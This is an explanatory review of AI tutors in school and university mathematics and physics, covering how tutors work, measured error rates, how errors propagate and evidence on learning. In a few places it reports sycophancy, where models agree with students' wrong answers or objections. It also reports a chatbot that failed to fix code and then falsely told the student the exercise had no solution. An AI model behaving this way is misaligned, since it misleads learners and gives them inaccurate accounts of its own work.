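# AI tutors in mathematics and physics: errors, reliability and effects on learning

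## What an AI tutor is and what one exchange with it involves

An AI tutor is a large language model (LLM) that a company, a teacher or the student has instructed to teach through conversation or feedback. LLMs, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text, and often images, and write their output piece by piece. Mathematics and physics students ask AI tutors to explain a concept, help with a step they are stuck on or check finished work. In some courses, the AI tutor also marks the work.

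Many students already use AI chatbots for schoolwork. In the 2025 round of PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), only 14% of students across OECD countries reported never or almost never using one for this purpose, while about one in five reported doing so almost daily (OECD, *Student school life and beyond*). *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 43% of US teenagers had asked a chatbot for help with a math problem.

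Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 from April and May 2026, found that 70% use AI for schoolwork. Of those users, 68% use general tools such as ChatGPT and 14% use a dedicated tutor, meaning software designed for teaching. A quarter sometimes use an AI's answer unchanged, and 43% have the AI check their finished answers.

### Four kinds of tutor

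A general chatbot has no particular instructions to teach. When a student gives it an equation, it will usually solve the equation and explain the solution unless the student asks it not to.

A study mode is the same chatbot with teaching instructions added. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), the one it launched for ChatGPT in July 2025 ran on custom system instructions, text that the company places ahead of the student's messages. These instructions tell the chatbot to offer guiding questions and hints instead of outright answers. A student can switch the mode off in the middle of a conversation, and OpenAI accepted "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes" so that it could revise the instructions quickly. Anthropic had introduced a similar Learning Mode for Claude that April, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's Study Mode will guide students to an answer*. OpenAI's *Introducing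 ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes reminders that redirect the conversation to study mode when a teenager seems to be shortcutting an assignment. Parents can also set hours when the mode is on by default.

Other tutors sit inside a practice platform. Khanmigo, from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, is the best known. Rori teaches mathematics over WhatsApp through predefined lessons. The British platform Eedi has tested a tutor in which Google's LearnLM model drafts messages and human tutors review them before the student sees them. Vanacore, Closser and colleagues (2026) review all three in *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors*. Unlike a bare chatbot, a platform can already hold the problem, the correct answer and a record of the student's earlier work, and can pass these to the model.

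Older intelligent tutoring systems, such as the long-running *Cognitive Tutor* and *ALEKS*, use problems, hints and error messages that people write in advance, rather than an LLM. *Applying Cognitive Tutoring in the use of Bioinformatics Tools* (2018) describes how an author builds a lesson with one common toolkit. The author designs the screen, demonstrates several correct and incorrect solutions, and attaches hints and feedback to the steps. The program then compares each of the student's steps with the stored solutions. If the author foresaw a mistake, the student gets a message specific to it; otherwise, the student may learn only that the step is wrong.

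All this writing took 200 to 300 hours for each hour of instruction in early systems, and better authoring tools cut that to between 40 and 100, according to figures collected in *Ruffle&Riley* (2023). But people can proofread a fixed set of questions until almost no errors remain. *Can LLMs be personal tutors?*, an essay from No More Marking, a company that assesses school writing, argues that for practice questions, LLMs should therefore be compared with a checked question bank, which contains hardly any errors. Defenders of LLMs often compare them with human teachers instead, replying to complaints about errors that teachers make them too.

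That point is fair for prepared questions but weaker for dialogue. A question bank cannot answer a student who asks why the minus sign changed, whereas an LLM can respond to any line the student writes. In most products, though, nobody checks the LLM's response before the student reads it.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a student has to solve 3(x − 4) = 18. The student writes 3x − 4 = 18, then 3x = 22, then x = 22/3, and asks whether this is right. The correct answer is x = 10. The student multiplied the x by 3 but not the 4, and the later steps follow correctly from that first line.

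The system first has to read the problem and the student's attempt, either as typed text or from a photograph of handwriting. If it misreads a minus sign as a plus, it will correct work the student never did.

Next the tutor needs the right answer, which a platform may supply but a chatbot has to work out. The model may make an algebra mistake, or it may accept 22/3 because the student proposed it. The second failure is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. A supplied answer removes much of the risk, but the software may still fail to recognize a correct answer because of the form the student wrote it in.

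The student's written lines don't show whether the wrong answer 22/3 is a slip by someone who knows how to expand a bracket or the result of a misconception. A misconception is a stable wrong idea that will produce the same error again, such as the belief in physics that motion requires a continuing force. Older tutoring systems handle this uncertainty with knowledge tracing, a running estimate of the probability that the student has mastered each skill.

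A worked case shows how much the estimate matters. Suppose that students who have mastered brackets still slip 10% of the time, and that students who have not mastered them answer wrongly 80% of the time. For a student whose past work puts mastery at 95%, the probability that this error is a slip is

(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 0.70.

For a student whose mastery stands at 30%, the same formula gives about 0.05. The first student probably needs a hint, while the second needs teaching. A chatbot given only the current message lacks this history, and Vanacore and colleagues cite evidence that LLM tutors are rather poor at estimating what students know, both at the start of a session and as it goes on. The diagnosis can also fail if the model identifies the correct addition in the second line as the error.

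Then comes the choice of how much to help. Teachers call partial help of this kind scaffolding: enough support for the student to take the next step, without the answer. For this equation the options run roughly as follows, from least help to most:

- "Try putting your answer back into the original equation." (The left side comes to 10, not 18.)
- "What does the 3 outside the bracket multiply?"
- A worked solution of a different equation, such as 2(x − 5) = 8, after which the student returns to the original.
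- "It should be 3x − 12 = 18, so x = 10."

The last option is answer disclosure, which leaves the student nothing to work out. The second option is typical of Socratic tutoring, which uses questions instead of explanations to guide a student to the answer.

Research on expert human tutors supports starting with indirect cues that prompt students to correct themselves. Vanacore and colleagues report that these cues tend to do more for learning than other kinds of feedback, but expert tutors also become more direct when a student is stuck. A tutor can therefore err by giving the solution to a student who only needed a few more seconds, or by continuing to question a student who doesn't know how brackets work. As an illustration, which they have not tested, Vanacore and colleagues propose a tutor that chooses its response based on its diagnosis of the student's error. If the error is probably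 a slip, the tutor encourages the student and prompts a self-check. If the student's mastery seems low, it first asks the student to explain the steps. If several misconceptions turn up, it gives a worked example and then a similar problem with heavy support.

The model then writes the reply, which can be flawed even if the plan is sound. It may contain a wrong intermediate step, bury the one useful question under five paragraphs, or give away the answer when it was meant to give a hint. The software then has to display the reply. LLMs usually write formulas in a code called LaTeX, which a program converts into normal notation. If the conversion fails, the student sees something like `\frac{22}{3}` instead of a fraction.

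Some systems also record a mark. A teacher's rubric, a list of criteria with the marks each one earns, might award nothing for expanding the bracket and one mark for solving the resulting equation consistently. A grader that checks only the final answer would not award that mark. On an adaptive platform, this grading error also affects which problem the student gets next, because the choice depends partly on the recorded mark.

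In a plain chatbot, one model handles all these steps in a single stream of text, and the diagnosis and the choice of help may never appear as distinct decisions. This makes it hard to tell which step caused a poor reply. Platforms can separate the steps, for example by setting the answer in advance or having another program choose the next problem.

### Why a pleasant, correct reply can still do harm

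Suppose the tutor answers: "Great effort, you're so close! Just distribute the 3 to get 3x − 12 = 18, which gives x = 10." The reply is correct and kind, but the tutor has done the one step the student needed to practice. The student copies it down and, on the next problem, rewrites 5(x − 2) = 20 as 5x − 2 = 20.

A clear explanation also makes people feel that they have understood. No More Marking recalls a puzzle raised by the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, in which physics students would read a chapter, say they had understood it, and then get the questions at the end wrong. No More Marking concludes that explanations are overrated and that students need questions, which force them to think and expose what they have not grasped. Explanations do seem overrated, but they are not useless. In research on human tutoring, they work best during a guided attempt at a problem, especially when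 students then restate them in their own words.

This also limits what we can conclude from students' opinions. In the Common Sense Media survey, 66% of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork agreed that it helps them understand the work and not just finish it faster, and 39% felt that they miss out on learning when they use it to complete assignments. Both answers may be accurate, but students who wrongly believe they understand the work would also say that AI helps them understand it.

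Politeness adds a smaller risk. The student's tidy arithmetic in the second and third lines deserves praise, but a beginner may take that praise as approval of the whole method. A beginner also can't tell from a fluent, friendly style that an explanation is wrong.

### How researchers tell whether students learned

A homework score earned with an AI tutor's help measures what the student and the tutor can do together, so it cannot show by itself that the student has learned anything. Finding out what the student can do alone requires an unassisted test, meaning one taken without AI. A tutor that hands out answers will raise homework scores and may lower scores on unassisted tests.

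Comparing students who use AI with students who do not can also be misleading. The Star reported in *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) that, in the PISA data, students who never or almost never had AI draft their writing assignments averaged 509 points in science, against 481 for those who did so daily or almost daily. The gap remains after adjustment for family background. AI might be harming learning, or students who were already struggling might be turning to AI more often. The OECD cautions that the pattern may reflect who adopts AI and how they use it.

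A randomized trial deals with this by assigning access to the AI at random. With enough students, the two groups should start out alike in ability, motivation and everything else, so a later difference in scores is probably due to the AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, ran such a trial with 211 undergraduates who studied an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay on it. Each time slot had two computer labs, one of which was randomly chosen to allow AI. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another about a week later.

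Only about 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI used it, so the comparison between the labs shows the effect of having access, which may differ from the effect of use. What the results mean also depends on what the comparison group gets, because it is much easier for a tutor to outperform a worksheet than a good lesson.

Trials use different tests, so researchers convert their results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. For example, if students without a tutor average 60 out of 100 on a final test, with an SD of 20, and students with the tutor average 65, the effect is (65 − 60) / 20 = 0.25 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the untutored students score between 40 and 80, and the average tutored student does better than about 60% of the untutored group.

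The size of a gain in SD depends on how spread out the scores are. Contractor and Reyes report a gain of 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) on the immediate test and 3.9 points (0.21 SD) a week later. The gain fell by almost half in points but by only a quarter in SD, because scores on the second test were less spread out. The same effect can appear between trials, since a gain of five points is larger in SD in a class of similar students than in one where abilities vary widely.

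## How often AI tutors get the mathematics or physics wrong

An AI tutor's error rate depends on how it is measured. Most tests count the share of problems for which the tutor gives the right final answer. Stricter tests also check every step of the solution. Tutors also write hints, questions and verdicts on the student's work, so some researchers read the whole conversation and count it as correct only if every statement in it is true. Others measure consistency, or whether the model gives the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded.

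An AI tutor can reach the right final answer through a wrong step. Suppose a car covers 60 km at 30 km/h and then 120 km at 60 km/h, and a student asks for its average speed. The tutor replies that the average speed is the mean of the two speeds, (30 + 60) / 2 = 45 km/h. This answer is correct, since the car covers 180 km in four hours, but the tutor's rule works here only because the car spends two hours at each speed. If both stretches were 60 km long, the trip would take three hours and the average speed would be 40 km/h, but a student who followed the rule would still answer 45 km/h.

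Whole conversations contain errors more often than single answers do, partly because they include more statements that could be wrong. If a tutor makes ten mathematical statements and each has an independent 97% chance of being right, the probability that all ten are right is 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74, so about one conversation in four would contain an error. Real errors tend to cluster on hard problems, so the true share would probably be lower.

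A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so consistent answers are not necessarily correct. A student who asks a question twice may notice a random error, but will not notice one that the model repeats.

### The record up to 2025

In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) asked ChatGPT for worked solutions to 75 textbook problems in algebra and statistics. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and could not read images, so the study used only problems without figures. Six undergraduates checked the solutions and on average rejected 32% of them, including 25% in elementary algebra and 47% in intermediate algebra. Every rejected solution had both wrong work and a wrong answer, so checking the final answers would have caught them all.

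They then generated ten solutions to each problem and kept the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. The error rate fell to between 0% and 2% in the three algebra subjects and to 13% in statistics, where a wrong answer was sometimes the most common one. Most of the algebra errors must therefore have been random, since the right answer still came up more often than any one wrong answer.

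The same study included a learning experiment with 274 online workers. Scores rose by 17 percentage points between the first and last test for people who saw ChatGPT's solutions, by 12 points for those who saw hints from human tutors and by 2 points for those who saw neither. The difference between the ChatGPT and human-tutor groups may be due to chance. Pardos and Bhandari had removed the faulty third of ChatGPT's solutions beforehand, so the experiment tested the value of correct AI explanations but not the effect of faulty ones on learners.

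Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Final Answers*, looked at models' conversations as well as their solutions. They generated 110 problems of 22 types, with answers, using Apprentice Tutors, an intelligent tutoring system for college algebra. Five OpenAI models got 85.5% of the final answers right on average. GPT-4o did best, at 97.3%, while o1-preview, a newer model built to reason at length, scored 85.5%.

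In the second part, evaluators played students. They gave each model the same 30 problems and asked it to tutor them without giving the answer, which produced 150 dialogues. Two reviewers then read each dialogue and judged the quality of the teaching separately from the correctness of the mathematics:

| Measure | Share of the 150 dialogues |
|---|---|
| High-quality tutoring | 90.0% |
| Correct final answer | 88.6% |
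| Every statement correct | 56.6% |

If every fully correct dialogue ended in the right answer, about 32% of all dialogues reached the right answer despite an error along the way. Some of the errors were in judging the evaluator's work. In a few dialogues the model rejected a correct answer or a correct step, for example because it treated √4 and 2 as different.

The 56.6% is a strict score because one error in a long dialogue counts as failure. The evaluators may also have behaved differently from real students. Results for individual models are unreliable too, since one reviewer found 22 of o1-preview's 30 dialogues fully correct and the other found 15. Still, the gap between 88.6% and 56.6% is large, and a test of final answers alone would have missed it. Boye (2025), in *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures*, also found that models reached correct answers through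 flawed logic on some of 50 newly written high-school problems.

Zhang and Graf (2025), in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, split solutions into steps and separated procedural errors from conceptual ones. An error is procedural if a solver who has the right idea slips in copying, arithmetic or algebra. It is conceptual if the solver misapplies a principle, like the rule about average speeds above, or misunderstands the problem. Zhang and Graf judged each step separately, so a step that followed correctly from an earlier mistake counted as correct.

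One test of four models used tasks chosen to be hard for language models, with ten problems of each type and three runs per problem. On products of two five-digit numbers, GPT-4o got 2 of 30 right, while the reasoning model o1 got all 30. On word problems that lead to quadratic equations, GPT-4o got 25 right and the other three models each got all 30. The hardest type for o1 was finding whole numbers that satisfy an equation such as 2x³ = 3y², which x = 6 and y = 12 solve. It got 25 of 30 right, and GPT-4o got 8.

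Procedural slips were the most common error overall, and in the multiplication problems they often occurred when the model added up the partial products. Conceptual errors were rarer and appeared mainly in the whole-number equations. A calculator can prevent procedural slips. Conceptual errors are worse in a tutor because the student may learn the wrong rule and use it again.

That ranking depends on the tasks, though, and slips are easy to make in five-digit multiplication. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted errors into finer classes and counted 230 errors of logic and reasoning, 185 of understanding the problem and 135 of arithmetic and algebra. Of the errors of understanding, 69 were misread figures, tables or graphs. Only 32 errors came from misremembered formulas or confused concepts, so models seem to get the mathematics they need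 right more reliably than they apply it.

### School mathematics in late 2026

Leading models have largely stopped making mistakes of this kind, such as expanding a bracket incorrectly, on school problems. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro achieved perfect scores on the 2025 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, and that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.8%.

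However, tutoring products do not always run on the leading models, because they have to answer quickly and cheaply. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes the models inside Khan Academy's Khanmigo. In experiments, Khan Academy compared GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 for writing replies to students and for checking their mathematics. When students bring their own math problems, o3-mini works out a solution for the tutor to consult. All three models date from early 2025 or before.

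GPT-4.1 is good at school mathematics but sensitive to wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model reword questions and kept only the versions that passed automatic checks for identical meaning. They turned off the randomness in the models' output so that any change had to come from the wording. GPT-4.1 solved 94% of the original grade-school word problems, but its answers to 15% of the problems changed with the wording.

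Some of this disagreement may come from the rewordings themselves. Human annotators agreed that 92–98% of the pairs they checked asked the same thing, so a few may not have. Nearly all the stronger models also fell to about 89% or 90% on the reworded problems, which would be expected if the same faulty versions caused errors in all of them. But Faghih and colleagues repeated the check with stricter judges and came to the same conclusions. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports similar instability on probability problems where human intuition tends to go wrong, both when the wording changed and when the prompt contained an incorrect suggestion.

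Smaller models can fail repeatedly on particular numbers. Kim and colleagues took templates of school word problems and filled each with about 100,000 combinations of names and numbers. They took the majority answer from many responses to each problem. On one template, with 16 responses per problem, two small models failed on only 0.03% and 0.06% of the versions. In a problem about colored juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, occurred when the problem contained the fraction 2/7. In one case, it calculated 84 × 2/7 as 12 instead of 24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly failed at 35 × 43.

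The majority vote that had corrected ChatGPT's algebra in 2023 could not fix these failures, because it removed random errors but left the ones the model made repeatedly. A student whose homework contains a number that triggers one of these errors will probably get the same wrong answer each time they ask.

The error rate in the messages that tutors send matters most to a student, and the few recent counts are low. In *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026), three annotators checked 146 tutor messages that made a mathematical claim, and all three rated 139 correct. Most of the doubtful cases were messages that an annotator could not decide on, and no annotator found incorrect mathematics in more than two messages. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a lower rate from a British trial, in which human tutors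 flagged five factual errors in 3,617 messages drafted by Google's LearnLM.

At LearnLM's error rate, fewer than 3% of conversations with 20 tutor messages would contain an error, compared with 43% of dialogues in Gupta and colleagues' evaluation. The comparison is rough because LearnLM is a newer model, the mathematics is different, and a tutor reading quickly may miss errors that a reviewer would find.

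Large platforms have too many conversations for people to read them all, so companies have to automate the counting of errors. Udeshi and colleagues count a math error when Khanmigo states invalid mathematics, rejects a student's valid mathematics or accepts a student's invalid mathematics. They use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's work, to find these errors. Measured against human experts' judgments, it misses 41% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the cases without one.

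If 5 of every 100 cases contained an error, the judge would catch about three of them and also flag about five of the 95 sound ones, so most of the cases it flagged would be sound. Khan Academy adjusts its totals for the judge's known error rates, which makes them useful for comparing two versions of the tutor, but the adjustment can't be used to identify which students received wrong mathematics. Khan Academy also reports how its metrics changed between versions, not the rate of math errors, so outsiders still don't know how often Khanmigo is wrong.

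### Physics and the misreading of diagrams

As in mathematics, AI models have become more accurate on physics problems that can be stated in text alone. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) tested models on university problems in mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics. They marked three solutions to each problem step by step, giving no credit for a correct number reached through faulty working. In late 2024, GPT-4o earned 85% of the marks in mechanics and 56% in electromagnetism. A year later, ChatGPT-5.1 earned 99% and 98% on a shorter version of the test.

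The older models lost many of their marks on questions that required spatial reasoning. In one electromagnetism problem, almost every model calculated the size of the effect correctly but gave the wrong direction for the induced current, which students find with the right-hand rule. Another problem required the models to work out from a circuit diagram how resistors were connected. The early models invented junctions or put resistors on the wrong branches, and earned 12–15% of the marks.

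It is less clear whether newer models still have trouble with diagrams. Donaldson and colleagues wrote 15 further problems that were impossible to solve without the diagram. Gemini 3 Pro scored between 96% and 100% in each subject, and ChatGPT-5.1 scored about 95%. The researchers conclude that diagrams are no longer a fundamental barrier.

In *A Dialogue-Based Framework for Correcting Multimodal Errors in AI-Assisted STEM Education*, Syal, Prince and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude and Gemini on textbook problems. The models averaged 96% on 100 text-only problems and 74% on 44 problems with an essential figure. On the problems with figures, Gemini 3 Pro scored 89%, GPT-5 70% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%. The drop can't be attributed to the figures alone, because the two tests used different problems and the text test used model versions specialized in reasoning, such as Claude Opus 4.1.

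A follow-up gives better evidence that misreading the figures caused errors. For each wrong answer, the researchers asked the model to describe the figure, corrected only visible facts such as the direction of an arrow, and asked it to solve the problem again. This fixed all 17 errors that they had classed as visual, but only four of the nine in which the model had misunderstood the problem or chosen the wrong physics. Students can use the same method if they read the figure correctly themselves.

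*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test of understanding, with wrong options designed to attract students with common misconceptions. The best-known inventories have been online for years, so a model may have learned their answers, but this one was new and unpublished. Its 21 questions cover relative motion in classical mechanics, such as how a falling object looks from a moving train, and many include hand-drawn scenes.

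The researchers gave each question 30 times to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model had to describe the picture, reason about the physics and then choose an option. The researchers coded all 1,890 responses, including the correct ones, for three kinds of error. A visual error is a wrong description of the picture, a physics error is a wrong use of a principle, and a coordination error is a choice that does not follow from the model's own reasoning.

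Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, compared with 62% for 267 first-year physics students. These scores don't fairly rank the companies, because GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning mode off and the Gemini models with theirs on. Accuracy also varied by question. All three models were right almost every time on 11 of the questions, but GPT-5.2 was right in fewer than half its attempts on five others.

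One of those five shows how a visual error works. Alice passes under a bridge on a boat, and a drone flies straight across the river. The question is whether the drone's speed as measured by Alice is greater than, equal to or less than its speed as measured from the bridge. If the drone has speed v, the boat has speed u and θ is the angle between their directions, the speed that Alice measures is

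√(v² + u² − 2uv cos θ).

The drone flies at right angles to the boat, so cos θ is zero and the result is greater than v whatever the speeds. GPT-5.2 described the drone as moving partly along the river. With θ below 90°, the result can be larger or smaller than v, depending on the speeds. In all 30 attempts, it chose the option that one cannot tell without knowing the speeds, which would have been right for the picture it described. About 84% of the students answered correctly.

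Tufino and colleagues then repeated the test of GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode on, at medium and high effort. Its average rose to about 85%, but the gain depended on the kind of error:

| Question | Main error with reasoning off | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, medium effort | Correct, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum in free fall | Physics and coordination | 60% | 100% | 100% |
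| Orbital motion | Physics | 43% | 97% | 93% |
| Liquid on a frictionless slope | Visual | 7% | 60% | 90% |
| Liquid on a slope with friction | Visual | 3% | 23% | 13% |
| Drone and boat | Visual | 0% | 7% | 13% |

Longer reasoning helps when the model already has the facts it needs. In the pendulum question, a weight on a rigid rod keeps circling while the whole apparatus falls, because the rod still pulls it inward. GPT-5.2 sometimes failed to account for this with reasoning off, and a longer derivation gave it more chances to do so. In the drone question, the mistake is in the starting description, so the model can check every line of its derivation without finding the error.

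The frictionless slope question is an exception, perhaps because physics alone nearly settles it. The surface of the liquid must lie parallel to the slope however the model interprets the drawing. The researchers also suggest that too much reasoning can hurt performance on visual questions, as in the fall from 23% to 13%. But with 30 attempts, that means four correct answers instead of seven, a difference that could easily be chance.

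When a model was wrong, it usually chose the same wrong option each time. On the frictionless slope problem, GPT-5.2 chose one wrong option in 93% of its 30 attempts, while the most common wrong option among the 267 students was a different one, chosen by 30%. A single model tends to misread the picture in the same way each time, which leads it to the same option, whereas students have many different ideas and guesses. Part of this contrast comes from the study's design, since one student who answered 30 times would probably also repeat themselves. But the models' most common wrong options often differed from the students', which suggests that most of the models' errors came from misreading the picture rather than from the usual misconceptions.

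Some responses with correct final answers also contained errors. On the slope with friction, GPT-5.2 once concluded that the liquid's surface would be steeper than the slope, which is physically impossible in that situation. It then misread the options and picked the right one. Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed the drawing of the frictionless slope in 23 of 30 attempts but answered correctly every time, because the mistake concerned an option it had no reason to choose.

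A single word could affect accuracy as much as a drawing. The English translation of one question used "comoving", which has a special meaning in relativity, and GPT-5.2 answered the question incorrectly in 97% of attempts. After the researchers changed the word to "attached", the model answered correctly in 80% of attempts.

The three sets of results on diagrams are fairly consistent if accuracy depends on the kind of drawing. Diagrams of circuits and of forces on a slope follow conventions that are common in models' training data, whereas perspective sketches don't. All three tests are small, however, and newer models have since come out. Updates can also change which questions a model gets wrong, so teachers may have to test a chatbot again after each one. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro within four months, and when the researchers tried its successor at a different setting, accuracy on one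 question rose from 13% to 100% while accuracy on the drone question fell from 40% to 17%.

### Advanced mathematics

At the research level, the answer is often a proof, so its correctness depends entirely on the steps. Aaron Pixton, a mathematician at the University of Michigan who keeps notes on using LLMs to understand difficult material, calls the models "poor explainers and good sanity checkers" in *Large Language Models in Math* (2026). He writes that their explanations of papers tend either to include so much detail that the important points are hard to find or to compress those points until they are wrong or meaningless. He considers summaries especially dangerous because a reader can miss a condition that the main result depends on.

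Using the model to check statements works better. Pixton writes a statement that seems true, or two that seem to conflict, and asks whether there is a simple proof or counterexample. If the model finds a flaw, Pixton can usually confirm it quickly. If it replies with a long argument, Pixton has to check that argument, which may take more work than it saves.

In one case, an LLM wrote a four-step proof. The first step contained a useful observation that Pixton had not made. The other three relied on lemmas (smaller results used to prove a larger one) that were "very believable" but had sketchy or incorrect justifications. Pixton spent a few days trying to understand and repair them before replacing them with a better argument.

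This is one person's experience, and Pixton expects others' to differ. AI has also had real successes, including a disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which Pixton names as a favorite. But Pixton points out that such successes hide a low success rate on problems experts expect to be hard.

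## How a tutor's error reaches the student

A mistake in a tutor's working does no harm if the tutor corrects it in the next line or the student catches it. Otherwise it can spread to the rest of the solution, the tutor's later replies and finally the student's own work.

### Errors within a solution

If each of the n steps in a solution is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole solution is right with probability pⁿ. For 20 steps that are each 99% reliable, this is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, so nearly one solution in five contains a mistake. The same calculation applies to the statements in a conversation.

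*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves a useful version of this rule. If ε is the chance of an error at each step, the chance that a solution of n steps is fully correct is at most e^(−εn), and nearly equal to it when ε is small. In the example, εn is 0.2 and e^(−0.2) is also about 0.82. The risk therefore depends on the error rate multiplied by the number of steps, so a model that makes half as many errors per step can write a solution twice as long at about the same risk.

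Some critics use the same arithmetic to argue that LLMs must fail at long answers. If each token (a word or piece of a word) has a 1% chance of being wrong, a run of 100 tokens is fully correct only 37% of the time. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that the risk is concentrated in the roughly 5–10% of tokens that are real decision points, while the rest follow almost automatically from the text before them.

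The same idea applies to the steps of a solution. Suppose that 4 of the 20 steps are real choices, such as which conservation law to use, and that the tutor gets each right 97% of the time. The other 16 are routine algebra, which it gets right 99.9% of the time. The chance of a fully correct solution is 0.97⁴ × 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 0.87. Adding 20 more routine steps would lower it only to 0.85, whereas doubling both kinds of step would lower it to 0.76. So a solution's reliability may depend more on how many hard choices it contains than on its length. Arbuzov and colleagues built their model from other people's results and have not measured its error rates on any one test, so it explains why pⁿ can be too pessimistic but not by how much.

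Models also correct themselves. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into the written reasoning of several openly available models and found that the models often recovered without outside feedback (*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*). If a model makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs half of them, a 20-step solution is correct about 90% of the time instead of 82%.

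Silver and colleagues saw both explicit and silent corrections. A silent correction can confuse a student. Suppose a tutor factors x² − 5x + 6 as (x − 2)(x + 3) and then writes that x = 2 or x = 3. The answers are right, but the factors give 2 and −3. A student who copies the solution has a wrong factorization and no sign that it needed fixing. Models that reason at length before replying may fix such errors before the student sees them.

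### Errors within a conversation

Each time the student writes, the model receives the conversation again, including its own earlier replies, so a wrong statement in one reply becomes part of the input for the next. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that after a mistake at a decision point, the later text tends to be consistent with the mistake, so errors cluster and the result is fluent but wrong.

If a student asks about a ball thrown straight up, the tutor might reply that the ball's acceleration is zero at the highest point. Only the velocity is zero there, and gravity accelerates the ball downward the whole time. Suppose the student then asks what force acts on the ball at that moment. By Newton's second law, F = ma, zero acceleration means zero net force, so a tutor that builds on its earlier reply will answer that there is none. This answer follows from the false statement, so the two replies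 seem to confirm each other. The student could expose the error by asking what happens next, since a ball with no velocity and no acceleration would stay where it is.

A student can correct a tutor's error immediately by objecting to it. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which ChatGPT gave the mean of some scores as 11. The student asked whether it wasn't 12.167, and ChatGPT apologized and agreed. In another conversation, ChatGPT was counting subsets when the student asked whether it mattered that the number 6 belonged to both sets. ChatGPT agreed that it did and started again. Both corrections took a single turn, but they depended on one student having the right value and the other noticing the overlap that ChatGPT had missed. A model may also accept a wrong objection, which is another example of sycophancy.

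Asking again doesn't always correct an error. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 senior computer engineering students about hallucinations, false statements that an LLM presents as fact. Several described a model that returned to the same failed solution however they prompted it. One wrote that it "gave me an incorrect answer and kept digging deeper." *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a programming experiment in which a chatbot failed several times to repair faulty code. It then told the student that the code had no fault and that the exercise therefore had no solution, and the student ended the session. The equivalent in mathematics would be a tutor that can't reach the textbook's answer and so tells the student that the textbook is wrong.

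### From one message to a whole session

The calculation for steps also works for messages. If each message has a probability e of containing an error, the chance of at least one error in a session of 20 messages is

1 − (1 − e)²⁰.

If 1% of a tutor's responses contain an error and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a session of 20 responses is 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, so a student would see an error in about one session in five or six.

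At the much lower error rate from the British LearnLM trial, about 0.14%, the chance of meeting an error in one session is below 3%. But a student who has two such sessions a week for 36 weeks reads 1,440 messages, which would contain two errors on average, and the chance of meeting at least one is about 86%. Not all of these errors would matter. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* lists the trial's five errors, and one was a foreign word for "triangle" in the middle of an English sentence. Another draft asked the student to explain why the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2, and the human tutor corrected the 2 to 3 before sending it.

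When errors cluster, fewer students see one, but those who do see it repeatedly. Suppose that 1% of messages are wrong and that each original mistake spoils four messages in a row, as in the conversation about the ball. New mistakes then begin in 0.25% of messages, and about 5% of sessions contain one instead of 18%.

### When the student relies on a wrong answer

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied what learners do when the tutor is wrong. They built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics it taught.

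Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes a study of 177 college students and adult learners. They worked through practice problems in a setting like an online course and used a chatbot as much or as little as they liked. They also had an online textbook and could search the web. A button under every reply let them report a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports.

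On average, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Learners who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for a group whose chatbot made none.

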